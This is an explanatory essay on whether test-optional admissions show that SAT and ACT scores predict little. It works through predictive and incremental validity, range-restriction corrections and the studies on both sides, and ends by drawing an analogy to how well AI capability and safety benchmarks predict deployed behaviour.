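# Do test-optional admissions show that test scores predict little, and what follows for AI benchmarks?

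## The question, and what it means for a score to predict

The SAT and the ACT are standardized tests that US high school students take when they apply to college. SAT scores run from 400 to 1600 and combine a maths score with a reading and writing score. The top ACT score is 36. Admissions offices consider these scores alongside the high school GPA, the average of an applicant's grades, usually on a scale to 4.0. Most four-year colleges no longer require a score. Nearly all of those are test-optional, so applicants choose whether to submit one. A few are test-free (or test-blind) and ignore scores even when applicants send them.

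Some people conclude from this that test scores add little to what an admissions office can learn from grades. They reason that colleges want students who will do well, and that colleges stopped requiring scores after decades of seeing how useful they were. The same reasoning extends easily to AI, where developers and buyers compare models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If a test as heavily studied as the SAT adds little, perhaps a benchmark score does too.

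Both sides of the admissions debate have made claims about scores that are precise enough to check. The Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, wrote in its *Letter to Universities Calling to End SAT/ACT Consideration* (2020) that scores "do not provide meaningful information beyond what is already in a student's file". Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues concluded in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (2025), using student records from several highly selective colleges, that scores carry important information "not available elsewhere in the application file". These claims contradict each other if they are about the same colleges and the same outcome, but otherwise both might be true.

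### How colleges came to drop the tests

Bowdoin College made scores optional in 1969, and for a long time few others followed. FairTest, which has promoted such policies since 1985, counts 280 test-optional colleges by 2000, 730 by 2005 and more than 1,050 by 2019 in *What is Test Optional?*. Its count is generous because it includes colleges that still require scores from a minority of applicants. Friedman and colleagues put the number at "several hundred" in early 2020.

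Then the pandemic closed the testing sites. Almost all of the Ivy League dropped the test requirement within about two weeks in June 2020, according to Higher Ed Dive, which described colleges as following one another's lead. The University of California went further and stopped considering scores in admissions in 2021, after a dispute over what its own students' records showed.

The best national data on how many colleges require test scores come from the Common App, a platform through which students apply to many colleges at once. *End-of-season report, 2025–2026* (Hughes, Correa and colleagues, 2026) shows that about 55% of member colleges required a score in 2019–20. The share fell to 11% once the pandemic had disrupted testing, reached a low of 4% in 2023–24, and was 5% in 2025–26. An earlier Common App count put the low at 5%, and that figure is still cited.

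These percentages cover only the Common App's members, which make up fewer than half of all four-year institutions (Palmer, 2026, *Will More International Students Enroll Next Year?*). The number of public members also tripled over the decade, from 117 to 363, so the 2019 and 2025 figures describe somewhat different sets of colleges. But new members can't explain a fall as steep as the one in 2020.

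As of December 2026, most U.S. colleges still do not require SAT or ACT scores, but the most famous ones are restoring the requirement. FairTest's *Overwhelming Majority of U.S. Colleges and Universities Remain ACT/SAT-Optional or Free* (2026) lists 2,182 colleges with confirmed policies for fall 2027 entry. Of these, 2,021 will not require scores and 161 will, one more than the year before. Eight of the twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the Ivy League with Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) will require them. The Dallas Express reported that Princeton's requirement returns for students entering in fall 2028, and Columbia's returns for the same class. Columbia was the last Ivy League university to decide, as Higher Ed Dive noted in June 2026, so every Ivy League university has now either restored a requirement or set a date for it.

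### Why the colleges did it

Columbia University went test-optional provisionally in 2020 because applicants had few opportunities to take a test, according to its *Update on Columbia College and Columbia Engineering Testing Policy* (2026). A college in that position might think the SAT is an excellent predictor and still waive it, because otherwise it would have to turn away applicants who had no way to take it.

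Bates College voted to go test-optional in 1984 and explains the policy as a matter of access. In the college's *Forty years ago a Bates faculty vote heard round the country* (2024), its head of enrolment calls the tests "rooted in inequity" and says the policy removes a barrier for talented students. This argument is about who gets in, and it is compatible with the scores predicting grades well, badly or not at all.

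Colleges also stood to gain. NACAC's *Test-optional admission during the pandemic and implications for college selectivity and enrollment* (2024), from the admission counsellors' professional association, cites evidence that the policies may bring in more applications and raise the average scores that colleges report to rankings. Those averages can rise even if a college admits no stronger students, because applicants with low scores tend to withhold them and many colleges average only the scores they receive. *The real reason that colleges go test-optional*, from the education news site The Hechinger Report, describes a University of Georgia study in which the mean SAT at adopting colleges rose by 26 points on average.

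Doubts about prediction played some part in colleges' decisions to go test-optional. The Education Writers Association lists among the motives of the 1990s studies in which the tests predicted first-year grades well but not overall success in college. So there is some basis for inferring from these policies that scores predict little. But colleges had other motives too, and a college's doubts about prediction are only as good as the data behind them. If a college analyzed its data before it voted, the vote adds no evidence beyond that analysis.

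Test-optional policies are also odd evidence that scores predict little, because colleges with these policies still read the scores they receive. They would have little reason to do so if they thought scores were worthless. Applicants, too, act as if scores matter. Hughes and colleagues found that in 2025–26 more applicants reported a score than did not, for the first time since 2019–20, although only one in twenty Common App member colleges required one.

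Likewise, the return of requirements at elite colleges doesn't show that scores predict a great deal. FairTest attributes it to those colleges' institutional reasons and to outside pressure, including from the Trump administration. But Friedman and colleagues say their research has been cited by Brown, Caltech, Dartmouth, Harvard, Stanford and Yale, and Columbia says a multi-year faculty review found scores "a useful indicator of potential student success". In these cases, the evidence to examine is the research or the review.

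### A class of five

An invented class of five students can show what such research would have to measure. Here are their high school grades, their SAT scores and their first-year college grades.

| Student | High school GPA | SAT | First-year college GPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3.0 | 1200 | 2.8 |
| Ben | 3.2 | 1000 | 2.6 |
| Carla | 3.4 | 1100 | 3.2 |
| Dev | 3.6 | 1300 | 3.0 |
| Ella | 3.8 | 1400 | 3.4 |

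College GPA is the criterion here, the later outcome that the score is meant to predict. The average SAT is 1200 and the average college GPA is 3.0. The *standard deviation* measures how far students typically lie from an average, and is the square root of their average squared distance from it. It is about 141 points for the SAT and about 0.28 for college GPA.

The *correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect one). In steps of 100 points, the students' distances from the average SAT score are 0, −2, −1, 1 and 2. In steps of 0.2, their distances from the average college GPA are −1, −2, 1, 0 and 2. Multiplying each student's two distances and adding the products gives 7. The squared distances add up to 10 for each measure, so the correlation is 7 divided by the square root of 10 × 10, or 0.7. On this pattern,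 a student one standard deviation above average on the SAT would have a college GPA 0.7 of a standard deviation above average.

A *regression coefficient* expresses the same relation in SAT and GPA points, as the slope of the straight line that best fits the data. In this class, students who score 100 points higher on the SAT have college GPAs 0.14 higher on average. *R²* is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictors account for. With one predictor, it is the correlation squared, so the SAT alone accounts for 49% of the variation in college GPA. A score's *predictive validity* is how well it forecasts its criterion, and the SAT's is high in this class.

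High school GPA predicts college GPA better, with a correlation of 0.8 (an R² of 64%). An admissions office that already has grades therefore needs to know how much adding the SAT improves the forecast. That improvement is the SAT's *incremental validity*.

In this class the SAT adds little to high school GPA as a predictor, because the two have a correlation of 0.7. If the SAT were related to college GPA only through what it shares with high school grades, its correlation with college GPA would be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The actual correlation is 0.7, and only the excess of 0.14 reflects information that high school grades don't already provide. The gain in R² from adding the SAT is the square of that excess divided by the share of the SAT's variation that high school grades do not account for (1 − 0.49, or 0.51), which is about 4 percentage points. With both predictors, R² is 68%.

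So in the same class, the SAT accounts for 49% of the variation on its own but adds only 4 percentage points to what grades account for. It is false here that the SAT predicts little, but arguably true that it predicts little beyond grades. People often confuse these two claims, and those who want to keep or drop the test can each quote the figure that suits them.

Even the 4 needs careful interpretation. With both predictors in the regression, the SAT's coefficient falls from 0.14 to about 0.055 per 100 points. Two students with identical high school grades and SAT scores 400 points apart would still have predicted college GPAs about 0.22 apart, which might matter to an admissions office. But five students are far too few to establish anything, and adding a predictor never lowers R² in the data used to fit the line, even if the predictor is random. Careful researchers therefore check their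 predictions on students they left out of the fitting. In real data, unlike in this class, college grades are also available only for the students who enrolled, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the measured correlation.

*Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test's incremental validity depends on what the admissions office already knows. The study covered about 13,000 applications to a US master's programme in public policy, where the test was the GRE, the graduate-school counterpart of the SAT. The researchers fitted models on eight admission rounds at a time and predicted first-semester grades in the ninth. Undergraduate GPA alone gave an R² of 8%, and adding GRE scores raised it to 31%. When the models also included measures of how strong each applicant's undergraduate institution was, R²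 was 18% without the GRE and 35% with it. After the researchers added hundreds of details from transcripts, recommendation letters, resumes and essays, the figures were 24% and 35%. The same test therefore added 23, then 17, then 11 percentage points as the models included more information about applicants.

A claim that scores add little is therefore incomplete until it names the outcome, the people and the other information in the file.

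### The same question about AI models

For AI the parts line up roughly like this.

| College admissions | AI models |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Model |
| SAT or ACT score | Benchmark score |
| High school grades | Earlier record: release date, training compute, developer, conduct of predecessors |
| College results | Deployed behaviour: what the model does, and with what results, when people use it |

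The match is loose, partly because successive models from one developer resemble each other far more than two applicants do, but it shows what to measure. A benchmark has predictive validity if models that score higher on it also do better in use. It has incremental validity if it improves on a forecast made from the earlier record without the benchmark. Newer and larger models tend to do better at most things, so a benchmark could correlate strongly with success in use and still barely improve on a forecast based on release date alone. As with the GRE, a benchmark that adds a good deal to a short record may add much less to a full one.

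Benchmarks come in two broad kinds. A capability benchmark tests what a model can do. GSM8K, an older example, consists of grade-school maths word problems, with a point for each answer that exactly matches the key. Humanity's Last Exam is newer and much harder, with about 2,500 expert-level questions across many academic subjects. A safety benchmark tests whether a model avoids harmful or unauthorised conduct. AgentHarm gives a model malicious requests and access to software tools, then records whether it refuses and, if it doesn't, how much of the task it completes. The criterion for a capability benchmark is useful work, and for a safety benchmark it is how the model behaves when it isn't being tested.

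In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine how the designers of 445 benchmarks support their claims. The benchmarks came from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their main concern was *construct validity*, whether a test measures the ability or trait it is supposed to measure, and they treat predictive validity as one part of it. Construct validity is harder to establish for safety benchmarks because they often target something like "harmlessness", and people disagree about how to define it.

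About 53% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31% of the articles compared the results with a more realistic setting. Even that comparison is far from a test of incremental validity, which would need deployment results for enough models and a record of what people knew about each model beforehand.

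## How selection distorts a measured correlation

Colleges have far more outcome data than AI developers do, but only for some of their applicants. The public policy programme that Gaebler and colleagues studied received about 13,000 applications but has grades only for the 2,159 applicants who enrolled. An admissions office must choose among all its applicants, so it wants to know how well a score predicts grades for all of them. Researchers can measure this only among people the office has already chosen, often partly because of that score. Similarly, a developer that releases only the models that pass its safety tests can measure how well those tests predict behaviour after release only among models that passed.

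The two correlations can differ greatly. Weissman (2019), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, cites a Swedish driving test in which the correlation between the two components fell by more than half when researchers looked only at people who had passed the first. Weissman also cites a 1993 study of a psychology programme that did not use the GRE in admissions. GRE scores there correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with performance in courses such as statistics, a much stronger correlation than in programmes that select on the GRE.

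### Selecting on the score alone

In the simplest case, a college admits every applicant who scores above a cut-off and considers nothing else. Its students' scores then vary less than its applicants' scores, which is called *range restriction*. The restriction is *direct* because the college selected on the score itself.

Direct restriction doesn't change the slope of the line. If a score 100 points higher goes with a college GPA 0.1 higher among applicants, it also does among admitted students. The scatter around the line, which is the variation in grades unrelated to the score, doesn't change either. But scores vary less among admitted students, so they account for a smaller share of the variation in grades.

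Let r be the correlation among applicants, and let u be the standard deviation of scores among admitted students divided by the standard deviation among applicants. If we measure both scores and grades in applicants' standard deviations, the slope is r and the scatter has a variance of 1 − r². Scores contribute r² to the variance of grades among applicants, but only r²u² among admitted students. The correlation is the slope times the spread of scores, divided by the spread of grades:

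r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose the correlation among applicants is 0.50 and selection halves the standard deviation of scores. The correlation among admitted students is then 0.25 divided by the square root of 0.8125, or about 0.28. R² falls from 25% to about 8%, although the test is as informative about any two applicants as before.

A researcher who knows u can invert the formula to recover the 0.50. This is the standard correction for direct range restriction. It assumes that the relation is a straight line with equal scatter all along it, and that the college selected on the score alone.

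### Selecting on scores and grades together

Few colleges do that. Suppose instead that a college adds each applicant's test score to their high school grades and admits the top 20% on the sum. Among applicants, both measures are standardised (an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), follow a bell curve, and are unrelated to each other. One extra standard deviation on either measure raises the outcome, say college grades, by 0.40 of a standard deviation, so each measure's correlation with the outcome is 0.40 among applicants.

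Among admitted students, test scores and high school grades have a correlation of about −0.64, because a student with a mediocre score needed excellent grades to get in, and one with mediocre grades needed an excellent score. Admitted students with higher scores therefore tend to have lower grades, and the two differences largely cancel when we compare the students' outcomes. Each measure's correlation with the outcome falls from 0.40 to about 0.13.

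The correlation is only 0.13 because the college relied so heavily on the two measures to choose its students. Those students would do about 0.8 of a standard deviation better than the average applicant, but a researcher who saw only the 0.13 might conclude that the measures had not helped the college choose.

The correction for direct restriction helps little here. Selection reduced the spread of test scores only to 0.78 of its original value, so the correction raises the measured correlation only from 0.13 to 0.16. Most of the fall came from the negative correlation between test scores and grades, which the formula leaves out.

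If the researcher instead uses regression to predict the outcome from scores and grades together, both coefficients stay at 0.40 in the original units after selection. This is because the college used only these two measures, so among applicants with the same score and grades, those it admitted are no different from those it rejected. R² still falls, from 32% among applicants to about 9% among admitted students, so studies that report coefficients and studies that report R² can give quite different impressions of the same data.

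Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated a similar process for physics PhD programmes. The simulated students had two independent traits, each of which accounted for 25% of the variation in later performance, and the programmes admitted the top 23%. Small also split the admitted students into a stronger and a weaker tier, because students in the same real programme mostly had similar applications. The correlations among those admitted depended as much on how the programmes had chosen them as on the traits' actual effects on performance. When programmes gave the traits the wrong weights, a trait that improved performance could even correlate negatively with it.

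### When the office sees more than the researcher

Regression coefficients are protected from selection bias only if the researcher has data on everything the admissions office used. Admissions officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and an officer who admits someone with a poor score usually has a reason. If that reason also predicts college grades and is missing from the researcher's data, admitted students with low scores will do better in college than their scores and high school grades suggest, and the test score will look less predictive than it is.

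Weissman compares this to Olympic decathletes. In the general population, people who are good at the long jump also tend to be good at sprinting, but among decathletes the two are negatively related, because someone weak at both would not have qualified. An admissions office might admit the top half of applicants by the sum of what the researcher can see and what the researcher can't. If the two are unrelated among applicants, their correlation among those admitted is −0.47. The negative correlation disappears only if the two correlate at 0.47 or more among applicants, which Weissman thinks is more than one would expect between things as different as test scores and research experience.

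Adding recommendation letters to the imaginary college shows how much this matters. Letters also have a true coefficient of 0.40 and are unrelated to scores and grades among applicants. The researcher has no data on letters and runs the same regression on scores and grades.

| How the college ranks applicants | Share admitted | Coefficient on test score | Coefficient on grades |
|---|---|---|---|
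| Admits everyone | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score + grades | 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score + grades + letters | 20% | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Score + 2 × grades + letters | 20% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Score + 2 × grades + letters | 5% | 0.20 | −0.01 |

Once the college considers letters of recommendation, the coefficients for grades and scores both fall by more than half. If it also counts grades double, grades appear to matter much less than scores, although the two matter equally. At a college that admits only 5% of applicants, grades seem not to matter at all.

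In *University of California admissions and the SAT*, the economist Jesse Rothstein (2026) argues that the more weight an admissions office puts on a measure, the weaker a predictor that measure will appear to be among the students it admits. Height, for example, matters in basketball but is only weakly related to performance among NBA players, because a short player has to be extraordinarily good to reach the NBA.

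Rothstein uses the argument against a University of California task force that found that the SAT predicted better than high school grades but didn't adjust for selection. If the university's admissions offices gave much more weight to grades than to scores at the time, the task force would have underrated grades. That weighting is plausible, but showing it would take evidence separate from the task force's finding.

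Friedman and colleagues, who also compare scores with grades among enrolled students, accept that unseen qualities could bias both coefficients. But they argue that if those qualities are related to test scores in the same way as they are to high school grades, the bias is the same for both, and we can still tell which predicts better. In the third row of the table, for example, both coefficients are badly wrong, but the comparison between them is right.

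The bias is not shared when the office gives the two measures different weights, as in the last two rows, or when the unseen material overlaps more with one of them. Letters from teachers, for instance, might reflect the same classroom work that produced the grades. So the reply is sound only under an assumption about how admissions offices behave, and that assumption matters most at very selective colleges. If such a college gives more weight to grades than to scores, a study of its students will overstate how well scores predict relative to grades, and the reverse is true if it gives more weight to scores.

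One way to limit the problem is to collect more of the information that the admissions office had. Gaebler and colleagues used applicants' files to predict a programme's admission decisions. Given one admitted and one rejected applicant, their model would rank the admitted one higher 89% of the time. They take this as a sign that differences missing from their data had limited room to affect decisions. They then used enrolled students' results to estimate the grades that the other applicants would have earned. Their R² figures of 8% without the GRE and 31% with it include these estimates. Among enrolled students only, the figures were 5% and 25%, so in this case selection had hidden a little of the predictive value of both the GRE and GPA. But the estimates assume that applicants who never enrolled resemble enrolled students with similar files. If the programme rejected people for reasons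 that the files don't capture, the adjusted figures are wrong too, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Grade ceilings and noisy outcomes

A measure can also lose spread because its scale has a maximum. An unweighted high school GPA can't exceed 4.0, so two students with straight As look identical even if one is far better prepared. Correcting for range restriction can't recover that difference, because it was never in the grades. Friedman and colleagues suggest that grade inflation has pushed more students up against this cap, which might help explain why test scores do relatively well in studies of selective colleges. The same problem affects benchmarks once the leading models all score near the top.

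Rothstein replies that admissions offices often see more than a capped average. The University of California uses weighted GPAs, which give extra points for advanced courses. More than two-thirds of Berkeley's applicants have a weighted GPA above 4.0, and their GPAs still vary enough for the office to tell them apart. Friedman and colleagues used unweighted grades, so a ceiling may have made grades look less predictive in their study, even if it wouldn't have affected an admissions officer with the full transcript.

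Outcome measures can have ceilings as well. About 63% of first-year grades in the Ivy-Plus data are an A or A−, which leaves little room for an excellent student to stand out from a good one. Gaebler and colleagues instead used grades from two required courses, in statistics and economics, where only 15% and 22% of students got an A.

Random error in the outcome also lowers a correlation. A student's GPA, for example, depends partly on which courses they took and who graded them. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that isn't random error, and random error in the outcome multiplies the correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability. If a test correlates at 0.50 with how well students really do, and the reliability of college grades is 0.64, the measured correlation will be 0.40. This error makes every predictor look worse than it is, but it lowers all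 their correlations in the same proportion, so it doesn't change which one looks best.

Differences in grading between colleges are harder to handle. The University of California task force pooled all the campuses, and Rothstein objects that a 3.5 GPA may mean different things at different campuses, though he isn't sure how this affected the result. Comparing students only with others at the same college avoids this problem but increases the distortion from selection, because those students have all been through the same selection. Weissman makes a similar criticism of a study of physics PhD students. The study controlled for the rank of the programme in which each student enrolled, so it compared students who had got into similar programmes, often for different reasons. Weissman argues that this hid part of the GRE's predictive value. No study design can avoid both problems using enrolled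 students alone.

### The dispute over corrections

Range restriction and noisy outcomes both make a test look less predictive than it is. For decades, psychologists who study hiring routinely corrected correlations upwards to compensate, and since 2022 they have been arguing about whether they corrected too much.

The best-known figure in the field is Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability tests and job performance, which was 0.51 after corrections. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that this and many similar figures were too high. They accepted the formulas but objected to the sources of the values of u.

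Correcting for restriction requires knowing how widely scores varied among the applicants, which most hiring studies don't report. Researchers therefore took the average restriction from the studies that did report it and applied it to all the others. But those studies had tested applicants, and firms had often used the scores to decide whom to hire. About 80% of studies instead tested people who already had the job and had usually been hired some other way, such as through an interview.

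The spread of test scores among those hired depends heavily on whether the firm selects on the test itself. If it hires the top half of applicants by test score, the standard deviation of scores falls to 0.60 of its original value. If it hires the top half by interview rating, and those ratings have a correlation of 0.50 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to about 0.92 of its original value. Using the first figure to correct a study of the second kind inflates the corrected correlation. One European review found an average correlation of 0.29 between ability tests and job performance and corrected it to 0.62, using a large adjustment for restricted spread, although 78% of its studies were of current employees.

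When Sackett and colleagues redid the estimates, the correlation for cognitive ability fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for structured interviews fell less, from 0.51 to 0.42, making them the best single predictor. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends "conservative estimation", which means not correcting for the restriction without a sound basis for estimating it.

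Many of Sackett et al.'s colleagues disagreed. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the case for leaving studies of current employees uncorrected. Critics pointed out that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none, and that a deliberately low estimate is still biased. They also argued that studies of applicants and of employees find similar correlations, which suggests that selection affects both about equally.

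Sackett, Berry and colleagues replied in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that they favour correcting when the information exists. On the similar correlations, they cited a 1984 review that separated the studies by design. The average correlation for ability tests was 0.34 among current employees and 0.30 among applicants whose scores the firm had ignored, but 0.26 where the firm had used the test to hire. They also checked the US government data behind the 0.51. Hunter had estimated that scores varied about 50% more among applicants than among the employees in each study. Sackett and colleagues estimated the difference at 6% in a newer set of studies of the same test.

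They seem to be right that the old corrections were too large. But making no correction probably leaves the correlation too low, for the same reason that the simple formula failed at the imaginary college. Suppose, as their own figures have it, that job performance correlates 0.31 with ability tests and 0.42 with structured interviews, and that the two correlate 0.30 with each other. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on the interview, the spread of ability scores shrinks by only 3%, but the correlation between ability and performance among those hired falls from 0.31 to about 0.25, because people with low ability scores tended to get in by interviewing well. A researcher who looked only at the spread of scores would see almost nothing to correct. Le and Schmidt (2006) warned about this kind of mistake, citing work in which the wrong model of range restriction led to serious underestimates.

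Some of the disagreement is about how to measure job performance. Most of these studies use supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend ability tests with evidence from other measures of performance. For example, ability predicts handgun marksmanship better than it predicts supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues concede that the ratings may be a poor measure and limit their conclusions to predicting those ratings. Others would drop corrections altogether. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls the use of corrected figures in selection "a dubious practice".

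Newer data have pushed the estimates down further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people. The average correlation with job performance was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, found that corrections now make little difference in about three-quarters of cases. They attribute this to employers increasingly asking for degrees, which makes the applicants for a given job more alike than the workforce as a whole. Using the whole workforce as the baseline therefore exaggerates the restriction. The matter is still disputed, and several of the critics co-wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025), which supports the tests for both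 hiring and admissions.

Admissions researchers can measure the restriction more often. Sackett and colleagues describe data from 174 colleges in which SAT scores varied, on average, 1.2 times as much among applicants as among enrolled students. These colleges admitted 62% of applicants, which would imply a ratio of 1.54 if they had chosen purely on the SAT. With the simple formula, a measured correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.41 using the actual ratio and 0.50 using the implied one. Even 0.41 may be wrong, and is probably too low, because the formula still treats the SAT as the only thing the colleges considered.

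## Studies of enrolled students: test scores against high school grades

When Brown, Dartmouth and Harvard restored test requirements, they cited a study of enrolled students, which is subject to all the distortions that come from selection. In that study, Friedman and colleagues matched admissions files to college transcripts for 14,620 students who entered several unnamed Ivy-Plus colleges between 2017 and 2023, excluding 2020. SAT and ACT scores predicted these students' first-year grades much better than high school grades did. Researchers at large public universities have mostly found the opposite, but I think both findings could be correct.

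### Ivy-Plus colleges

First-year GPAs at these colleges averaged 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.47. The researchers converted ACT scores to the SAT scale and fitted regressions that all adjust for the student's college and year of entry.

| What the model includes | College GPA per 100 SAT points | College GPA per point of high school GPA | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.170 | – | 18.6% |
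| High school GPA | – | 0.206 | 4.7% |
| Both | 0.166 | 0.105 | 18.9% |
| Both, plus background | 0.105 | 0.097 | 22.7% |
| Both, plus background and high school attended | 0.099 | 0.154 | 62.2% |

Adding test scores to high school GPA raises R² by 14 percentage points, while adding high school GPA to test scores raises it by only 0.3 points. The pattern is the same for other outcomes. For example, scores account for 24% of the variation in the share of A grades, and high school GPA accounts for 6%.

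The effect on any one student is modest. With background controls, an SAT score 100 points higher goes with a college GPA about 0.105 higher, which is a third of a letter grade in roughly one course out of three. More than three-quarters of the variation in GPA remains unexplained. Friedman and colleagues report that students with a 1200 were 42 percentage points more likely than those with a 1600 to get at least one grade of C+ or lower. The coefficient in their table implies a gap of 26 points with the full set of controls, so the 42 probably comes from a model with fewer controls.

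About 15% of the students had been admitted without a score. With controls, their GPAs were 0.114 below those of students who had scored 1400. Each 100 points on the test corresponded to a GPA difference of 0.105, so their GPAs were similar to those of students who had scored about 1290.

The best-known result is that scores predict college grades "four times" as well as high school GPA does. The figure is a ratio of slopes, not of R². SAT points and GPA points are different units, so the researchers compare the gap between 1200 and 1600 on the SAT with the gap between 3.2 and 4.0 in high school GPA, which they consider equally large among applicants. They put the difference in college GPA at 0.43 for the SAT gap and less than 0.1 for the high school GPA gap. Opportunity Insights, a research group that published a summary of the study, gets "four times" from these rounded figures. The unrounded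 coefficients give 0.42 and 0.08, a ratio of more than five. But some of the paper's results are per standard deviation, and the standard deviations used there give a ratio of 3.9, so four is a fair summary.

The ratio falls to 2.3 when the model compares students from the same high school. One standard deviation of test scores is then worth 0.215, against 0.092 for high school GPA. The score coefficient hardly changes at this step, but the coefficient on high school GPA rises by almost 60%. A 3.7 from a school that grades harshly can mean more than a 3.9 from a lenient one, and comparing classmates removes that problem. (The R² of 62% is less impressive than it looks. Many high schools probably sent only one or two students, and a model with a separate term for each school fits those students almost perfectly.)

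I think 2.3 is the more relevant figure for admissions, because admissions officers know which high school an applicant attended and, as Rothstein points out, can look up how earlier students from that school performed.

Friedman and colleagues' data do not fully support their claim that the rest of the application file lacks this information. They had one number for four years of high school work, and no measure of which courses a student took, what the teachers wrote or how good the essays were. As the GRE study showed, a test score adds less to the prediction when the model includes more of the file.

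Scores also predict careers better than high school grades do at these colleges. *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2026) linked admissions data from several Ivy-Plus colleges to tax records. Higher scores predicted attending a top graduate programme or working at a prestigious firm. High school GPA was nearly unrelated to either, unless the researchers compared students from the same high school. This is useful support, but it isn't fully independent, because John Friedman worked on both studies and the same colleges may be in both.

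### Public universities and Chicago graduates

Joyce, Afrouzi Khosroshahi and colleagues (2026), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System*, found the opposite in a large urban university system. Among students who entered between 2010 and 2019, a one-standard-deviation increase in high school GPA was four to six times as predictive of graduating within six years as the same increase in SAT scores.

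The system has 11 four-year colleges, according to City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* (2026), a commentary by a self-described fan of testing. The gap between high school GPA and test scores was smaller for predicting college GPA. An increase of one standard deviation in high school GPA was associated with a college GPA 0.36 higher, compared with 0.14 for test scores, a ratio of about 2.6. The gap widened when the model accounted for which high school each student had attended.

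Joyce and colleagues also forecast outcomes for students who entered from 2020 to 2024, whose data they had not used to fit the models. Forecasts from high school GPA alone were only slightly less accurate than forecasts that also used test scores, because most of the variation in college results comes from things other than test scores. The scores were still informative, with a slope of 0.14 per standard deviation.

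Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark of the University of Chicago found much the same for 55,084 graduates of Chicago's public schools who went straight to a four-year college. All Illinois students took the ACT at the time, so the study wasn't limited to students who had chosen to take it. AERA, the association that published the study, reported in the press release *Research Finds that High School GPAs Are Stronger Predictors of College Graduation* (2020) that high school GPA was five times as strong a predictor of college graduation as ACT scores. After adjusting for student backgrounds and college characteristics, the chance of graduating ranged from 20% for students with a high school GPA under 1.5 to about 80% for those at 3.75 or above. At many high schools, ACT scores had no relation to college graduation.

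The adjustment for colleges probably makes the ACT look weaker, because high scores help students get into colleges where most people graduate, and comparing students at similar colleges removes that benefit. This is also why the Chicago result is compatible with AEI's *Higher Standards, Higher Completion Rates*, which reports that colleges with higher-scoring entrants tend to have higher completion rates. That report compares colleges, which also differ in money, teaching and much else. Third Way's *What Matters Most for College Completion* finds no strong relation between test scores and graduation among students with similar high school GPAs. Among students with similar scores, those with higher GPAs are much more likely to graduate.

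### The University of California

In a 2007 study, Saul Geiser and Maria Santelices followed University of California students through four years of college and found that high school grades predicted better than test scores. In 2020, the university task force that Rothstein criticises found that test scores predicted better.

Some of the difference may reflect real change over time. Institutional researchers at the University of California (2020) examined how first-year students did relative to others taking similar courses, which avoids comparing grades from lenient and harsh courses. Scores and high school GPA each independently predicted how students did. But scores had become more important relative to GPA over time, as the SAT became a better predictor and high school GPAs varied less.

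Without controls, the task force's standardised coefficients were 0.38 for the SAT and 0.22 for high school GPA. With controls for background, campus and major, both were 0.34. Rothstein also argues that even the task force's data favour grades once the model includes students' backgrounds, but the equal coefficients don't quite support this.

### How much of the SAT's predictive power is family background?

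Rothstein's main objection to the SAT is that it predicts college grades largely because it measures family advantage. Students from richer families tend to get higher SAT scores and higher college grades, so anything else that tracks family income would predict college grades too. Rothstein's examples include the value of the parents' car and knowledge of the rules of lacrosse. No college would want to select on those, so a measure's ability to predict grades isn't enough to justify using it.

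To show how much this matters, Rothstein compares the SAT's coefficient with that of high school GPA in four studies, before and after controlling for background. The last two columns below are recalculated from the coefficients Rothstein quotes.

| Study | SAT coefficient | High school GPA coefficient | Fall in SAT coefficient | Fall in ratio of SAT to GPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothstein, California in the 1990s | 0.906 → 0.725 | 0.583 → 0.604 | 20% | 23% |
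| California task force, 2015 data | 0.38 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.34 | 11% | 42% |
| Friedman and colleagues | 0.166 → 0.099 | 0.105 → 0.154 | 41% | 59% |
| Chetty and colleagues, prestigious jobs | 0.207 → 0.131 | 0.037 → 0.156 | 37% | 85% |

Rothstein reports that the ratio falls by 62% and 79% in the two Ivy-Plus studies, but the quoted coefficients give 59% and 85%. The errors go in opposite directions and don't affect the argument.

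Using a ratio matters more. The ratio can fall because the SAT coefficient falls or because the high school GPA coefficient rises, and only a fall in the SAT coefficient suggests that the SAT was a proxy for background. In the study of careers, the GPA coefficient more than quadruples, which accounts for most of the 85% fall in the ratio. In the task force's data, the SAT coefficient falls by only 11%.

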